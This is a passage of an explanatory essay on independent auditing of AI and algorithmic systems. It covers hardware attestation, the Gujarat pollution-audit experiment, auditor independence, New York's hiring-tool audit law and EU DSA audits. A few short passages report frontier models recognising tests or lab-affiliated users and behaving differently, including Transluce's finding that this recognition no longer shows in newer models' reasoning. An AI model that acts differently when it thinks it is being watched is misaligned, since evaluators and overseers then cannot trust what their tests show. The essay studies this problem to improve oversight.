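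In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that protected models on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors handled 4% to 8% less work in a given time than unprotected ones. The loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches of requests. They also ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights entirely inside the protected areas of ordinary processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a similar result for graphics processors, with an overhead below 7% for a model with eight billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. The overhead can be higher for a service that keeps switching between models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites research in which unprotected systems swapped models faster.

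With this overhead, attestation is practical for models ten times the size of the one in the zkLLM test. Cai and colleagues also consider it a promising way to prove which model a service runs, though providers would have to adopt it.

The saving requires trusting more people. If the manufacturer's signing key leaks or the chip has a flaw, someone could forge the evidence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that the industry has generally chosen low overhead over resistance to physical attacks, so customers also have to trust the cloud company to keep intruders away from the machines. That is acceptable if the hospital is worried about a dishonest software vendor renting space in someone else's data centre, but much less reassuring if the AI developer owns the data centre.

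The fingerprint also covers only what the chip measured at launch. If the program loads its weights or instructions later, it must check those against a published fingerprint too. Otherwise the hospital will have good evidence that the approved program is running, but no evidence of which model it has loaded. The fingerprint also gives no evidence about the paging system, which runs on another computer.

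### The right program can still be a bad one

None of these methods would have caught Volkswagen, because the deception was part of the approved program. The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so its fingerprint would have matched in both places, and a secure chip would have confirmed the match. An auditor could have found the deception by reading the code, if she had access and knew what to look for, but people can't yet read a large neural network that way.

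Measuring the cars on the road worked because that is where they were supposed to perform. The hospital can do something similar by choosing patients for its chart review after they have gone home, so that neither the vendor nor the software could have singled out those cases when the tool scored them. The nightly fingerprints would show that version 4.2 ran throughout with the audited settings, and the charts would show how well it performed.

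An evaluator can learn a lot about a frontier model's everyday honesty from records of real work, if users' privacy allows it. But to test for the most serious risks, such as whether the model would sabotage a power station, she can't wait for a real opportunity to arise. She has to invent one, and the model may notice that it isn't real.

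## Who makes sure that the auditors are independent and competent?

The sepsis auditor found an untested release, which was bad news for the vendor. If the vendor chose her, pays her and will decide next year whether to rehire her, she had a financial reason not to find it. A competitor who overlooks such problems could charge less and write a more favorable report, and a hospital might not be able to tell which auditor had checked properly.

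In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) observe that companies also commonly pick and pay their own auditors in financial accounting, food safety and carbon offsets. They ran an experiment to see what happens when companies no longer do so.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered private audits of highly polluting plants. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

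The plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings, even though the rules looked strict. Every audit team needed members with particular scientific degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

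Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
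- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know they were coming. The regression results imply roughly these figures:

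| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when engineers rechecked | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented figures that would not attract attention. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

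Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped such readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, since the board reserved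 its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders.

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. With a higher fee but no rechecks, for example, auditors could collect the fee and still take bribes.

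Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the study, reports that the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had still not begun on-site rechecks four years later. Its officials read the audit reports instead, which would not catch a plausible false number. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how honest Gujarat's actual system is. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, which had no existing system of private auditors to reform, considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

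### What could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since it requires only a fund and someone to run it.

Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. There may be enough auditors for ordinary AI products. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate of around 80 specialised AI assurance companies in the UK alone. A public body could draw the sepsis vendor's auditor from firms with medical experience.

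Assigning auditors by lottery is much harder for frontier AI. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models at specialist nonprofits and government-backed institutes. These organisations also specialise, Apollo in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so a lottery could easily send the wrong experts. A draw between two or three suitable organisations would still prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient one. But each organisation would expect to meet the same few developers again, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

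Rechecks worked well in Gujarat because the engineers could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a fixed limit. Similarly, two more doctors could recheck the hospital's chart review by reading a sample of the same charts, and a second evaluator could rerun many tests of a frontier model. It is less clear how to recheck a judgement about the overall risk from a company's internal use of AI. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions from evidence as ambiguous as METR's at Anthropic. If their pay depended on agreement, each would gain by guessing what the other thought.

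An honest report also has to have consequences. Gujarat's plants had reason to believe that the board would act on bad readings, and in the year before the study the board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, similarly argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier AI models safe.

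### Enron and the oversight of auditors

Gujarat's auditors were mostly small operators charging low prices, but prestigious auditors can fail too. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001, weeks after admitting it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting.

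These fees meant that Andersen could lose more than $50 million a year by upsetting the managers it was supposed to question, though they don't prove that its auditors kept quiet for money. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

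Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit decides who may audit companies listed on American stock markets, investigates audits and fines firms that break its rules. The Act also restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

However, Congress let listed companies keep paying their own auditors, and they still do. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

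### Who could pay instead?

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies agreed in a White House accord to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that helped design the safety controls under review.

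Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules would probably bring her business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. He has the same interest as Desai, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that undercutting is a real problem.

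In their glossary, Groves and colleagues define an assessor who has a contract with the company as a second party. Under that definition, an auditor hired by the sepsis vendor would not count as a third party, however honest she was.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes industries, or the whole industry through a levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, though they have little reason to pay for investigating harms that their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted to see progress towards one by the end of 2026.

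The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Joining the fee scheme would be voluntary, however, and companies that expected a bad report would have the least reason to join.

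Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of those companies, would convene its founding members and provide the first money. A common fund would make it harder for one company to buy a favourable report. But if the industry controlled the fund, auditors might still hesitate to publish anything that all the companies disliked.

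Even if someone else pays the auditors, they still depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. A commenter on Buck's forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* drew the comparison with Arthur Andersen. Buck agreed that the problem was concerning but replied that his organisation, the AI safety group Redwood, mostly avoids it because it doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers. He said that losing them would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. An assessor in that position can be blunt, though it may also have seen less of the developer's systems.

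### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards from financial auditing. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they owned. Auditors would also avoid relying on any one client for too much of their income. Accountants often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%, which could mean auditing most of the industry. A firm could meet the limit more easily if it also audited ordinary products such as sepsis tools.

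Another safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which people who leave a developer can't audit it and auditors can't take a job there. But former employees often understand best how a developer works. Where a long ban would exclude too many of them, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's leadership. The lead auditor could then be in charge in name only, while the former employee does the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, since research on financial audits found that such a requirement improved results.

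Some evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts. Unlike the PCAOB, the forum can't take away anyone's right to practise.

Financial rules also don't stop auditors from becoming friends with the people they audit. In a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who are given a desk at the company and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls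 the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. An auditor who keeps her distance from the staff is less likely to hear that testing "usually waits". The Gujarat experiment offers little guidance on embedded auditors, because its auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. Replacing embedded auditors every year or so would limit their friendships with staff, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

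### Accrediting and training auditors

An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess organizations that certify AI management systems. The standard does not cover a laboratory that measures how many sepsis cases a tool catches, or an evaluator that looks for deception in a frontier model, so a hospital that sees "accredited" on a report needs to ask what the assessor is accredited to do.

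For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate programme, with a basic qualification for all auditors and additional ones in fields such as cybersecurity. They want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee the programme and have the power to withdraw accreditation. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Over many audits, it could measure how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would directly test whether the claims they audit are verifiable in practice.

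To prevent the AI industry or the auditors from controlling this body, several governments would appoint many of its board members from outside both groups. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or plan to, so their employers would be early candidates for accreditation.

There is less agreement about what auditors should know. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, standards or related training. They broadly agreed that auditors need technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience in managing risk, and that it is more realistic to expect all three from a team than from one person. They agreed less about what auditors should do. Several people with a background in fields such as finance wanted to keep the word "audit" for work under definite rules, while others used it as convenient shorthand with clients.

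The interviewees favoured certifying professionals but disagreed about who should do it, and some doubted that it would make audits much better. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. Fifteen interviews can't show what the whole field thinks, but the doubts are worth taking seriously because the interviewees stand to gain if their occupation becomes a recognised profession.

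Credentials can't solve the problem of independence anyway. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates, and Arthur Andersen employed thousands of qualified accountants.

### Can auditors keep pace?

Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. The independent evaluators are very small by that standard. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 in January 2026 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI alone requires about a third of its staff.

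Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and graduate students as auditors, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also warn that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear that a developer could sue over a report that damaged its share price. Limited legal protection for auditors would help, but too much would leave nobody liable for a careless audit.

More auditors won't be enough if their methods stop working. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The average effects were small. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, and that this is no longer visible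 in newer models. He said the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

Commercial auditors have started to test more often. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI insurance and standards company, that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This is much better than an annual certificate, but a model could still change several times between tests.

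### The case against early licences

Whoever licenses auditors has to decide what a competent auditor does, and that decision may soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that standards bodies usually take years to update a standard, while AI can change greatly in months, and they warn against locking in immature practices. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards already limit what auditors examine. To pass a licensing exam a few years ago, auditors might have learned to look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised them. An auditor who relied on that method with newer models could wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

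Licences could also exclude useful critics. ProPublica's reporters had no auditor's licence when they tested COMPAS, and neither did Buolamwini and Gebru when they tested face-labelling services. A company with a clean report from a licensed auditor might more easily dismiss people like them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that matter most to people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

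These are good reasons not to prescribe methods yet and not to require a licence to publish test results. They are much weaker objections to rules about auditors' financial ties, because a ban on auditing a company in which the auditor owns shares will make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. Governments could therefore begin with disclosure, independent payment and random rechecks, and require accreditation only for audits that a law or contract relies on. Anyone could still test a product and publish the results without accreditation. Under these rules, an honest auditor with a poor method could keep her accreditation, and a recheck would expose the weakness only if the second auditor used a better method.

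## What happened when laws required outside checks of algorithmic tools?

Two laws already make companies hire outside auditors for their algorithms. One, in New York City, covers some hiring software, and the other, in the European Union, covers the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU's AI Act will add outside checks for some high-risk products, but those rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

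### The impact ratio

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that help employers screen or assess applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

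The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the share of its candidates who advance. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most successful group to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

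Local Law 144 sets no minimum for a tool to meet, so the audit it requires is an evaluation. According to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it. Both groups get a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, women reach the interview at one-ninth of the men's rate. This example clearly illustrates Gerchick and colleagues' criticism that the audits use metrics that don't represent how employers use the tools.

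Missing answers cause more trouble because they can hide a low ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants left the question about sex blank, and none advanced. If all 40 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were men, the men would have the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.79. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing answers, which is reasonable because the guesses could be wrong. But Gerchick and colleagues found that once they allowed for missing data, the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

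An audit may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so one employer's bad results may not show up in the average. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

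Two employers could therefore buy the same program and have different duties. An employer needs an audit if it gives the program's score 50% of the weight in its decisions and an interview and past experience 25% each, but not if it gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and experience 30%. Applicants can't see these weights. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

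In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) investigated what outsiders could learn under these rules. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

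Wright and colleagues explain why their findings don't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might believe that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted its documents where the students didn't look, or notified candidates by email. Or it might have an audit and be keeping it secret. Only some of these are breaches, and the students couldn't tell from the website alone which explanation applied.

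Wright and colleagues could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate because nobody outside the companies knew how many the law covered. They call this lack of public knowledge "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One published a bias audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover the tool.

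The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The city's hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with bad results may not have published them. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit business said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't say why.

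Employers have a reason to hide a bad result. Fines go up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. But a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more, and the law doesn't protect employers who disclose it. Selective publication is therefore the more plausible explanation for the good results, although the published reports alone can't prove it.

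Gerchick and colleagues later searched more widely, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. The researchers knew of no public collection kept by the city. Employers or auditors often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so people could check whether a tool had become fairer only if they had saved the earlier report.

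### One problem or seventeen

A regulator can ask an employer for records that a student can't see. Wright and colleagues thought that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, had no power to investigate without a complaint. But the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 on the law's first two years and found that the department could look for violations on its own initiative. It rarely did, according to Timko and Schmidt's summary of the report, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

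The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Some complaints may never have reached it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. A hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Many applicants would also have no reason to call, because they wouldn't know about the tool if the employer gave no notice.

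The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. These were potential violations that no one had ruled on, so the true number could be lower. But the counts differ so much that at least one of the two public bodies wasn't checking properly. It was more likely the department, which had a formal workbook for such investigations and an arrangement for technical help from another city office, but largely neglected both.

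Neither count includes employers that published nothing. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply publicly.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Its claim about non-compliance is weak because it had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also wouldn't commit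 to investigating every potential violation the Comptroller had found. These refusals leave the main gap in enforcement, because a better hotline does little to detect employers that have told nobody they use a tool.

The department's attitude may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

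Connecticut's law borrows from New York's but doesn't require an audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell people when an algorithmic tool plays a substantial part in a decision, and what data it uses. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut courts may also consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test, one that New York's law partly removes. But applicants may see the results only if somebody sues.

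### Eighteen negative reports out of nineteen

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The European Commission designates these services by name, so the public can tell which companies must be audited. The auditor assesses whether the service meets its obligations, including those on illegal content, the protection of children and the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the report must include recommendations.

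The first reports, from 19 providers, appeared at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, counts "negative" reports for 18 of 19 platforms. That figure combines qualified opinions, in which the auditor finds that the company complied apart from stated exceptions, and adverse opinions, in which the failures are serious enough to affect the overall conclusion. The 18 could therefore include platforms with a single modest lapse as well as platforms with many grave ones.

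The platforms chose and paid these auditors, just as polluting plants chose and paid theirs under Gujarat's old system. The European auditors did publicly report some of their clients' failures, perhaps because they are large firms with reputations to protect, or because they knew the Commission would read the reports. But reporting some failures doesn't show that they looked hard enough to find the rest.

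### Declining to give an opinion

An auditor that can't reach a conclusion issues a "disclaimer of opinion". The Commission had opened formal investigations into six platforms and one search engine. KPMG links these investigations to two disclaimers that each covered an entire audit. Auditors also issued disclaimers on particular obligations at every platform under investigation.

TikTok's auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors because the European Commission had proceedings under way. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) points out that this left TikTok's methods of working out users' ages unexamined.

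An auditor has reason to be cautious, because the Commission can compel evidence the auditor never saw and might reach a contradictory conclusion. As a result, the audits provided the least information about the matters that most worried the regulator, and the public had to wait for the Commission to finish. An auditor could avoid some of this by publishing the tests it ran and their results, and leaving the legal conclusion to the Commission.

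### The same rule, tested three ways

Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firm EY audited all but TikTok. The researchers chose obligations that apply to all four platforms and that an auditor can't assess from documents alone.

| Obligation | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the system recommends content | Auditor compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Auditor checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Auditor could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
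| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are known, with "reasonable certainty", to be minors | Auditor said it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate | Auditor accepted the age that users state | No opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
| Target no ads by profiling with sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Auditor found that advertisers can't select such categories | Auditor relied on contracts that assign responsibility for the data | Auditor tested whether the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

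These tests support very different conclusions. Under the standard Meta's auditor used for Facebook and Instagram, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. Advertisers can still target people who have recently looked at cots, even if a platform blocks keywords or removes "pregnancy" from its targeting menu. The Facebook and Instagram reports were also nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two services differently.

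The Commission's rules give auditors wide discretion because they require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no thresholds. For example, an auditor who accepts stated ages and one who demands an error rate can both argue that they have followed the rules.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while other platforms' auditors gave positive ones on evidence that looked no better. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, but the incentive is worrying, because an auditor that is frank about what it couldn't test makes its client look worse than a competitor's client. Readers could judge such reports more fairly if each conclusion came with a separate statement of how much the auditor could test, as the assurance levels proposed for frontier AI would require.

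Relying on what a platform says about itself can also mislead an auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. Accounts that had never commented on anything were told "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provides explanations would have missed that these were false.

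Solarova and colleagues recommend testing platforms with simulated users. For the rule on ads to minors, an auditor could create some accounts that behave like teenagers and others that behave like adults, record the ads each one sees, and look for signs that the teenage accounts' ads follow their interests. This tests the platform's behaviour instead of its paperwork. But small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result, and the platform may change its algorithm a week later. The researchers also favour a method from their own field, and they read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe better tests.

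### What happened after the bad reports

The second round of Digital Services Act audit reports came out in November 2025 and covered 23 services. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation obligations than on any others.

X, formerly Twitter, replaced its first auditor with BDO. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) accuses the company of doing this instead of working to implement the first auditor's recommendations. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change auditors, and a new auditor may be more independent than one that has grown comfortable. But if a company can drop its auditor and leave the recommendations unanswered, it has little to fear from a bad report. The Commission could prevent this by requiring the new auditor to report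 on each of its predecessor's recommendations.

The Commission has shown that it will punish companies. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that it fined X €120 million. The audits' contribution to enforcement is less clear, because the Commission was already investigating seven services when the auditors wrote their first reports.

### Self-assessment under the AI Act

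The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before putting a system on the market. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and access to essential services, providers do the assessment themselves. They check their own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and sign a declaration that the system complies.

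An outside body must take part in the assessment in two situations. The first involves biometric systems, such as those that identify people's faces at a distance or infer their emotions. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt instead. If neither is ready in time, they will need an outside assessor. The second involves AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. This would normally include a sepsis tool, because EU law usually requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

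In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus moved the duties for the listed uses, including hiring and biometrics, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. There are therefore no results yet to compare with New York's.

New York and the EU will treat the same program for ranking job applicants very differently. In New York, an outsider has to calculate one set of ratios. In the EU, the vendor will have to address risk management, data quality, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but no outsider has to confirm any of it before the program goes on sale. A job applicant might reasonably prefer an independent check of one important number to a company's assurance about everything, though she would be better off with both.

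The AI Act does define more clearly which hiring tools it covers. Coverage depends on what the provider intends a system to do, so software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates is on the Act's list of covered uses regardless of how much weight an employer gives the score. A provider can claim an exemption by arguing that its product poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, as most software that ranks applicants does.

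### Five conditions

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | No, it depends on the weight an employer gives the tool | Yes, the Commission names the services | Mostly, it depends on the system's intended purpose |
| Fixed metric | Yes, but with no pass mark | No, auditors choose their own tests | Not yet, because key standards are unfinished |
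| Access | Auditors often can't see the vendor's model or training data | Platforms must give auditors the data they need | Authorities can demand the technical file; outside bodies assess only some systems |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website | Reports, without their confidential parts | The technical file stays private |
| Enforcer | A city department that has relied on complaints | The Commission, which has issued a fine | National authorities, from December 2027 |

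Any competent auditor can calculate the metric in New York's law, but outsiders don't know who has to report it. The EU's law makes clear who has to report, but auditors can test the same obligation in ways that aren't comparable. Of the two laws in force, New York's has the more damaging problem, because when no audit is published, outsiders can't tell whether one was required or done. In the EU, a platform that published nothing would plainly be in breach, and a reader who distrusts the audit of YouTube can look up what the auditor did and criticise it, as Solarova and colleagues have.

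A clear rule about when an audit is required also makes enforcement cheaper, because New York's department could start from a list of employers instead of waiting for hotline calls. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that produces a simple score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and would put all the audits in one public collection. This would require audits of some tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. A cheaper option would keep the present scope but make every large employer in the city file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. The statement would include the weight the employer gives to each criterion. Some employers would still lie, but the department would have a specific claim to check against their records.

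Neither change would remove an employer's reason to hide a bad ratio. To do that, the city would have to make hiding the ratio worse for employers than publishing it, either by raising fines or by giving them a limited period to fix a biased tool before anyone could use the published audit against them. Such a grace period would be hard on applicants the tool had already rejected, and a city can't protect employers from federal law.

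## What outside checks must frontier AI developers accept?

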